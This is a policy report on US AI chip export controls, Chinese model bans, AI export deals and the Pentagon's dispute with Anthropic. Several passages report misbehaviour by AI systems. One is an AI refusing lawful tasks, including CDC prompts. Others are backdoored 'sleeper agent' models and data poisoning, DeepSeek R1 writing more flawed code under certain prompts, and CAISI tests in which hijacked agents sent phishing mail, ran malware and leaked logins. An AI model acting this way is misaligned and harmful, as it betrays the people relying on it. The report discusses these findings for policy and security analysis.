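The rule came during a scandal about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that traces illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 at $4.6 billion, and cites press reports that the company was Nvidia's largest importer in Southeast Asia. US investigators suspect that some of those chips went on to China.

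The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). It later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). On November 17, 2026, the two departments took the unusual step of confirming an open criminal investigation, in a statement from the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

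Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long denied that the company's best chips were reaching China illegally, but on December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he testified that Nvidia grew suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes.

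It is less clear what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, knew and when. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he learned of the government's investigation in 2024. The Straits Times reports that he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. These accounts can both be true if Huang knew of the investigation but did not believe its premise. Senators will probably pursue the matter further.

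Huang's admission shows that Nvidia now believes smuggling happens, but not that Megaspeed did it or that Nvidia helped. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), and a Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" about China sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Political opponents have also suggested that Nvidia bought access to China with its $25 million donation to Trump's ballroom project, which came a couple of months before the government allowed H200 sales. Both allegations remain unproven, and the White House denies any conflict of interest.

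The hearing also covered Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes the suspicion and denies sharing secrets.

On December 8, prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed and its Chinese customers had obtained restricted Nvidia technology through an elaborate scheme to evade the controls (Chastain, 2026, *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed*). Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, values the alleged scheme at billions of dollars. Megaspeed had earlier denied wrongdoing, and no court has yet tested the evidence.

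### How many chips got through

The largest published estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would mean roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

The estimate comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, but Nanos and colleagues set out some public evidence for it. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap has an innocent cause. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they were sent, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears in China's data as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's data as an export to China. The prices are stronger evidence,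 because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. From such data, Nanos and colleagues infer at least $11 billion of AI hardware in 2026.

Public data support only part of the larger figure. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, which would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. Evidence for the rest has to come from earlier years, other routes or SemiAnalysis' private sources. The firm believes the largest route runs through the United States itself. Large-scale smuggling is now hard to doubt, but outsiders cannot check whether the total is 1.5 gigawatts or half that.

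Using a much stricter method, C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Its researchers counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and they say their findings almost certainly understate the trade. The $13.4 million and $11 billion figures differ partly because they count different things and partly because outsiders can see so little of the trade.

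### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

Chinese developers have given some of the best evidence that the controls constrain them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In a December 2025 technical report, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. Admitting this weakness does little for sales, which makes the explanation more credible, although a developer has some reason to blame its shortcomings on Washington.

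The lag between Chinese and American models is weak evidence of whether the controls worked. It has shown no clear trend since 2023, but American developers multiplied their own compute over those years. The steady lag might therefore mean that the controls had no effect, as sceptics can argue, or that they cancelled out some other Chinese gain, such as distillation. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. The controls were also never fully in force. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. They could also rent almost any chip until November 2026 and smuggle chips throughout. Supporters therefore say that the United States has yet to try the controls properly, while opponents reply that controls nobody can enforce for four years are of little use.

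Opponents also say that the ban hands China's market to Huawei. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero, and he has valued that market at about $50 billion a year. Opponents argue that the lost revenue would have paid for American research, and that developers who learn to use Huawei's software may stay with it when Huawei starts to export. The zero figure is misleading if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right about smuggling, and Huang has a commercial interest in Nvidia being allowed to sell more chips. Patel and colleagues, who criticise Nvidia's conduct, favour some restrictions but think that badly designed ones damage American interests.

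Huawei's growth is partly due to the controls, but breaches of them also contributed a good deal. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses two dies, so that stock alone was enough for about a million chips. Because TSMC made the dies, those chips are poor evidence that Chinese industry rose to the challenge of American sanctions.

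Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. BIS restricted its export to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected Huawei to be able to make millions of chips in 2025 and then to run short of memory in 2026. That prediction came true for the reason given. This suggests that the United States gets more from controlling a few components and machines that China cannot yet make than from controlling finished chips, which are easier to smuggle.

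The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI training, though nobody has measured well by how much. The argument that they created Huawei's AI business is weaker, because China wanted such a business before 2022 and has continued to promote it even with Nvidia's H200 on offer. But a real drawback of the controls is that they removed Nvidia, Huawei's strongest competitor, from much of the Chinese market.

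### Whether they slow the PLA

None of this shows much about China's armed forces, the official reason for the controls. The most direct evidence comes from a C4ADS study of Chinese government records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. They bought the chips from companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts.

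That is about $30,000 per chip, close to the usual price of an H100 elsewhere. If most of the 56 chips were comparable to the H100, three years of controls had not made such chips much more expensive for the buyers Washington most wants to stop.

Such purchases can meet military laboratories' needs because the laboratories need so few chips. The 16 H100s requested in one PLA notice have a combined TPP of about 250,000, or two percent of the remote-access threshold. A PLA contractor could rent 40 times as many and still stay below it. Separate rules forbid exports to Chinese military users in any quantity, but they work only when the seller knows who the user is. A licensing system designed to stop the training of frontier models is poorly suited to stopping a laboratory that needs only two servers.

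The controls probably have a larger effect indirectly, by limiting the quality of the Chinese models that PLA contractors can download. But contractors can also download open-weight models from American companies, which reduces this effect. ChatBIT, for example, was built on Llama.

The military case for the controls could become much stronger if the PLA wanted to run thousands of AI agents to search foreign networks for flaws. A unit doing this would need a great many chips running continuously, whereas a chatbot for documents needs only a few. Smuggled servers would not easily meet that need, so the number of chips in China would directly limit military operations. Public purchasing notices do not show the PLA buying on that scale, though it would probably keep such purchases secret.

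Researchers could get better evidence by comparing what PLA units pay for Nvidia and Huawei chips over time, and how often sellers fail to deliver. A widening premium for American chips would indicate that the controls are having an effect. Researchers could also check whether units that ask for Nvidia hardware settle for Huawei's, and whether the resulting systems perform worse. Many of the notices are now offline, so this work would depend mostly on records researchers have already saved.

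## Government bans on Chinese models and US promotion of American ones

US chip controls limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, but once a model is released, a government that distrusts it can only refuse to use it, as many have done. The United States also runs a programme to sell American AI to other countries. Both the refusals and the sales programme rest on the claim that a model's maker, or the government with power over that maker, could use the model against the people who rely on it. Some American allies have begun to worry about American AI for the same reason.

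### Bans on DeepSeek since January 2025

In late January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, its free chat app reached the top of Apple's US download chart, and the first government bans followed within days.

| Government | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | January 31, 2025 | Told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek |
| Texas | January 31, 2025 | Banned DeepSeek from state devices |
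| Australia | February 4, 2025 | Ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek from their systems and devices |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Several ministries, including defence, blocked DeepSeek, and the privacy regulator halted new downloads by the public |
| New York and Virginia | February 10 and 11, 2025 | Banned DeepSeek from state devices |
| US Commerce Department | March 2025 | Told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices |

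South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent. It let public downloads resume in April 2025, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms, but none of the bans on official devices appears to have ended.

Most of these orders name DeepSeek but not its Chinese competitors, so officials barred from using DeepSeek may still be free to use Qwen or Kimi. Naming only DeepSeek made some sense in February 2025, when most foreigners had heard of no other Chinese chatbot, but makes much less sense now.

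### US federal law

Congress avoided this gap in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent hedge fund High Flyer, or companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the defence secretary may waive the ban case by case, for research and testing or for work such as counterterrorism. Section 6604 requires the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek and its successors from intelligence systems.

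The definition of banned AI is broad. According to the law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), it takes in anything developed by:

- DeepSeek, High Flyer, or an entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports;
- a company based in one of the four countries, or under their influence without safeguards against it;
- a company on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US lists of restricted parties;
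- a company that the Pentagon has listed as a Chinese military company.

Contractors are also barred from using these models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Freshfields expects that companies will have to certify compliance before winning a contract, and that a false certification could expose them to a fraud claim under the False Claims Act.

Compliance may be difficult because a model's nationality is not always obvious. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A defence contractor whose programmers used Composer 2 could have been using a Chinese model without knowing it. It is unclear how much retraining, if any, would make such a model American under the act.

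No equivalent law covers civilian agencies. In June 2025, senators and representatives of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act to fill that gap. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) explains that a federal council on purchasing security would publish and update a list of AI from the same four countries, and federal agencies could not use anything on it. The bill apparently has not become law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed only one enacted law as of August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images and deepfakes. If Congress does not pass the No Adversarial AI Act before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

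### What running a model locally does and does not fix

The simplest risk is that data goes to China. DeepSeek's privacy policy says the company stores users' data on servers there, and a 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services. If an official pastes a draft briefing into the app, those services could then obtain it. But if a ministry downloads DeepSeek's open weights and runs the model offline, the briefing stays on the ministry's own computers.

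Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees could not use DeepSeek's app, but the company was already offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers from its own data centres.

Running a model locally does not protect a buyer from behaviour hidden in its weights. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Nobody can find such a rule by reading billions of parameters, and a buyer who does not know the trigger may never use it in testing.

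No one has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted a trigger of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which tested the weights of DeepSeek's R1 directly in 2025. R1 ordinarily wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time, but this rose to 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the party line than something DeepSeek had done on purpose.

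A developer's nationality is also an imperfect guide to this risk. In October 2025 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute showed that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters, though the trigger only made them produce gibberish. American developers also train on the open web, where anyone can post documents.

R1's censorship is also partly built into its weights. DeepSeek's app adds a filter that local copies lack, but R1 still deflects questions about Tiananmen Square when run locally. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to address this. The search company Perplexity did so using about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics, and released the result as R1 1776.

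The risk of dependence is harder to judge. Beijing cannot switch off a model that a government has already downloaded, whereas an American company cannot guarantee continued access to a model it rents out over the internet. But models become outdated within months. A government that has built its software and trained its staff around Chinese models will want the next version, which the developer or the Chinese state can decide not to release.

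The case for banning the app is therefore strong, while the case for banning the weights rests more on caution. That caution is reasonable for a weapons programme but less clearly justified for a university laboratory with a small budget. Congress treated the app and the weights alike in section 1532, but this probably does little harm because the ban covers only defence work.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

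The US government published its main technical evidence on September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that American models outperformed DeepSeek's on nearly every measure. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model. Although DeepSeek is known for low prices, one American model matched V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks at a 35 percent lower cost on average. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives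 as the American models did.

The security results were worse. A hijacking test checks whether an AI agent working for a user will follow malicious instructions it comes across, for instance in an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on frontier American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details in a simulated environment. In a jailbreaking test, where harmful requests are worded to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

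The hijacking finding should worry a government buyer most, and it applies even to a model run locally. If a local agent can send email, an outsider who hijacks it can make it send out internal data.

The jailbreaking gap matters less than its size suggests, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and this applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss too.

Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, objected in October 2025 that CAISI had found no backdoors, spyware or stolen data, and that the government had presented ordinary engineering weaknesses as a threat from China. His first point is fair. Being easy to hijack is a sign of hasty safety training, and a careless American start-up might do no better. But a buyer has good reason to avoid an insecure product whatever the cause. Hartford's objection is a stronger argument against Commerce Secretary Howard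 Lutnick's claim that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", since CAISI had tested only one foreign company.

The specific scores are also out of date. In CAISI's 2026 tests, for example, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. The security ranking may have changed since 2025, so a government that wants to justify a ban on security grounds would be wise to repeat the hijacking test on current models. The warnings have done little to deter other users. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, though from a low base.

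### Companies' own restrictions and the distillation dispute

American developers also decide for themselves whom to serve. Anthropic already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies could sign up through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. In September 2025 it closed that route by excluding any organisation that companies from unsupported countries own by more than 50 percent, directly or indirectly, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to advance their own. An executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. (BIS used a similar ownership test a year later, in its rule on rented chips.)

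Customers can evade an ownership rule by lying about who they are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with it. According to Anthropic, resellers ran many of the accounts and mixed the distillation traffic with that of ordinary customers. The company also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

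Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its own R1 into smaller models, so on these figures Claude's answers might have improved a few skills of DeepSeek's models but cannot account for the models as a whole. MiniMax's total is large enough to matter a good deal. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and account data that outsiders cannot check.

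Anthropic responded with software to detect suspicious patterns of use, stricter checks on new accounts, and changes that make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. It also began sharing warning signs with other developers. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

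The security argument against distillation is that it gets around the chip controls by letting a developer short of compute copy skills that an American company needed a great deal of compute to produce. Anthropic adds that the copies may lack the original's safeguards. But distillation is a standard technique, and American developers use it on their own models. Using it on a competitor's model breaks the terms of service, but whether it breaks the law is less clear. The developers' own conduct also weakens their complaint. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books.

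How much distillation matters for security depends on how much Chinese progress relies on it, and nobody has published a good estimate. The crackdown should provide one, because if Chinese progress has relied heavily on distillation, the Chinese lag should lengthen over 2027. However, tighter rules on rented chips will make it hard to isolate the cause.

### Selling the American package

Banning Chinese models does not by itself supply foreign governments with American ones. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote exports of a "full-stack" AI package. The package includes chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security software and cloud services, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. A country that buys all of this from American companies has little left to buy from Huawei or DeepSeek,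 and would find it expensive to switch suppliers later.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, issued in April 2026, invited groups of companies to propose packages that American officials could present abroad as a standing offer. The agency received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), and the Commerce Department approved the first 33 in November.

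The winning consortia get help from American diplomats, faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). On November 30 the department opened a second track for companies that want support for a single deal and cannot offer every layer.

In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government might end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The first list offers some evidence for this concern. Salesforce, one of the 33, sells business software and AI agents, and says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. To have strategic value, the programme would have to win customers who would otherwise have bought Chinese technology, or who could not have afforded the American package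 without federal financing. The Commerce Department could show this by publishing which contracts the consortia won and who else bid.

### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

The largest deals so far have come from the Gulf. The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre complex that OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 are building in Abu Dhabi, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, the complex would hold 500,000 to 670,000 chips.

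American terms for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have loosened in stages. When the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology there in 2024, G42 had to cut its ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers, as CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* recounts. The Trump administration signed a broader AI agreement with the UAE in May 2025. In July 2026 BIS put the country in the same export category as many of America's traditional allies. Under the rule, which the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out, these buyers can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

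- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise.

G42 and Core42 are supposed to become American companies by that date. If they do not, they must apply to keep their approval. To get advanced chips, everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the approved list. The commerce secretary must decide on requests to join the list within 30 days. Approved buyers remain subject to the separate US bans on dangerous uses and users. A BIS officer stationed in the UAE works with local authorities to watch for diversion.

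Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, object that the administration gave up its leverage for very little. BIS had written its security conditions, including limits on Chinese remote access, into export licences, so dropping the licences also removed the conditions. They see no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, had already called critical commentary on the rule "inaccurate" in an interview and argued that the change would make AI more secure (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

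BIS has since repaired part of the damage. Its November rule on large rentals to Chinese companies very probably covers G42, because the UAE rule left restrictions on end use in place. Leber and colleagues also fear that model weights will be less well protected now that American officials have less authority over Emirati data centres, and the November rule does not address this.

Qatar got a more cautious deal on November 23. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promises approval for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate and 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The terms cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor them. The department has not published the details, but the fixed number of chips and continuing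 supervision mean Washington can withhold approvals if Qatar breaks the terms, whereas it has much less left to withhold from G42.

### France's contract with Mistral

Some US allies have concluded from the bans on Chinese models and the promotion of American ones that relying on any foreign AI is shortsighted, which Washington did not intend. By this reasoning, a French general should be wary of OpenAI as well as DeepSeek.

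In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to a Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court. Even if Microsoft was right, the episode gave officials across Europe a concrete reason to worry that an American president might have the power to interrupt their work.

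In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the Paris company that builds Europe's best-known models. All the armed services and several public research bodies, including the atomic energy commission, can use Mistral's models and software. The ministry's AI agency supervises the work, and the models run on infrastructure under French control. This gives France much the same independence as DeepSeek's open weights give the PLA.

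Choosing Mistral means using models that are weaker than the best American ones. The gap may hardly matter for translation, document searches and much staff work, but it could matter a great deal in cyber operations.

Gulf governments are hedging too, even as they buy American technology. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, has put more money into a data centre near Paris that Mistral will anchor. Leber and colleagues take this as a sign that MGX wants options outside the American and Chinese systems.

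France's military AI still depends partly on American suppliers. Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, built the French military's classified AI supercomputer with Orange. This dependence is easier for France to accept than reliance on a rented model, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer within hours. Chips already installed in a French data centre keep working, so an American embargo would take years to do harm.

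## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, a domestic supplier, citing a concern similar to French officials' worry that an American supplier might one day cut them off. Defense Secretary Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the US government exclude it from sensitive systems on security grounds. A court in California later struck down most of the government's actions against Anthropic, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the part that keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems.

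### From classified work to an ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. With few exceptions, neither side contested the facts it sets out. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers. Anthropic went through an 18-month vetting process to get its top-secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

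Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its general staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", and Hegseth extended that demand to every AI contract in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging arguments and draft clauses with the Pentagon's Emil Michael.

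Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. His main concern about surveillance was the law, because AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that legislators had not foreseen. For example, US agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could cheaply turn millions of these records into files on individuals. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

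On February 24, Amodei met Hegseth. According to a colleague who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

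Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential. They are not strictly incompatible, because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable. But a government that seriously feared sabotage by a company would be unlikely to force it to supply more software.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

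### The orders of February 27 and the designation of March 3

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

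Taken literally, these orders reached far beyond defence. In her first ruling on the case, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin wrote, for example, that the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and that a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defence contractor.

The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies cut off or suspended access within days. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it. The company estimated that the orders, if they stood, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Meanwhile, officers were reportedly using Claude in the war with Iran.

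The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. Anthropic received a notice the next day, but its brief to the appeals court says it received the determination itself on March 19 (Anthropic, 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer, meanwhile, had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth had called the decision "final" three days before Michael wrote the memorandum, so the memorandum is poor evidence of Hegseth's reasons.

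### The two statutes

Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left Pentagon systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains how it works.

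| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Much the same list, plus extracting data, ending in "otherwise manipulate" |
| Systems | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
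| Other steps | Consult officials, obtain an intelligence risk assessment (a Pentagon rule), notify Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, beforehand unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

The main legal dispute is about the first two rows. An adversary who subverts a system sounds like a spy, whereas "any person" who manipulates a product could be almost anyone who affects how it works.

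Section 3252 does not allow the defence secretary to keep a company out of civilian agencies, or to make contractors drop it for unrelated work. The Justice Department did not defend Hegseth's announcement as written. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work. The § 3252 designation even allowed a contractor to use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a Pentagon national security system, which is hard to reconcile with treating Claude as too dangerous to supply directly.

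Because of the difference in courts, Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, which it did on March 9. Section 3252 also bars court review where the government limits what it discloses about its reasons. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare argued that the bar might protect only the decision to withhold information, and that Anthropic had several other ways around it.

### Testing the Michael memorandum

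Michael's memorandum contains nearly all of the Pentagon's reasoning. In it, he wrote that the risk grew during the negotiations from a manageable business problem to an "unacceptable national security threat".

Michael's main technical claim was that the Pentagon would have to run "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or back doors. He said Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

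The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicts most of this. Anthropic's role in a deployment ends when it delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. After that, the company cannot alter the model, shut it down or read soldiers' prompts. The model's weights stay fixed, so it cannot drift. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this account, and its lawyers eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

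They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter the next model before delivering it. Anthropic's experiments with hidden triggers showed that this is technically possible, but any developer could plant such a trigger. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other black-box models, and Michael had no evidence that Anthropic planned to make secret changes.

An open refusal is much more likely than sabotage. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, so a new version might decline a lawful order that the previous version would have carried out. In 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Testing should catch most such refusals, but combat creates situations that testers did not anticipate. This risk is the Pentagon's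 best technical argument for exclusion, although it supports careful testing at least as well.

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any wider role. The military would therefore not have needed permission for an ordinary strike. Even so, it was a bad offer. If a swarm of missiles were approaching faster than people could react, no commander should have to wait for a software company's approval. The offer also weakens Amodei's argument about reliability, because a phone call would not make an unreliable model reliable. Exceptions defined by both sides in advance would have been better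 for everyone.

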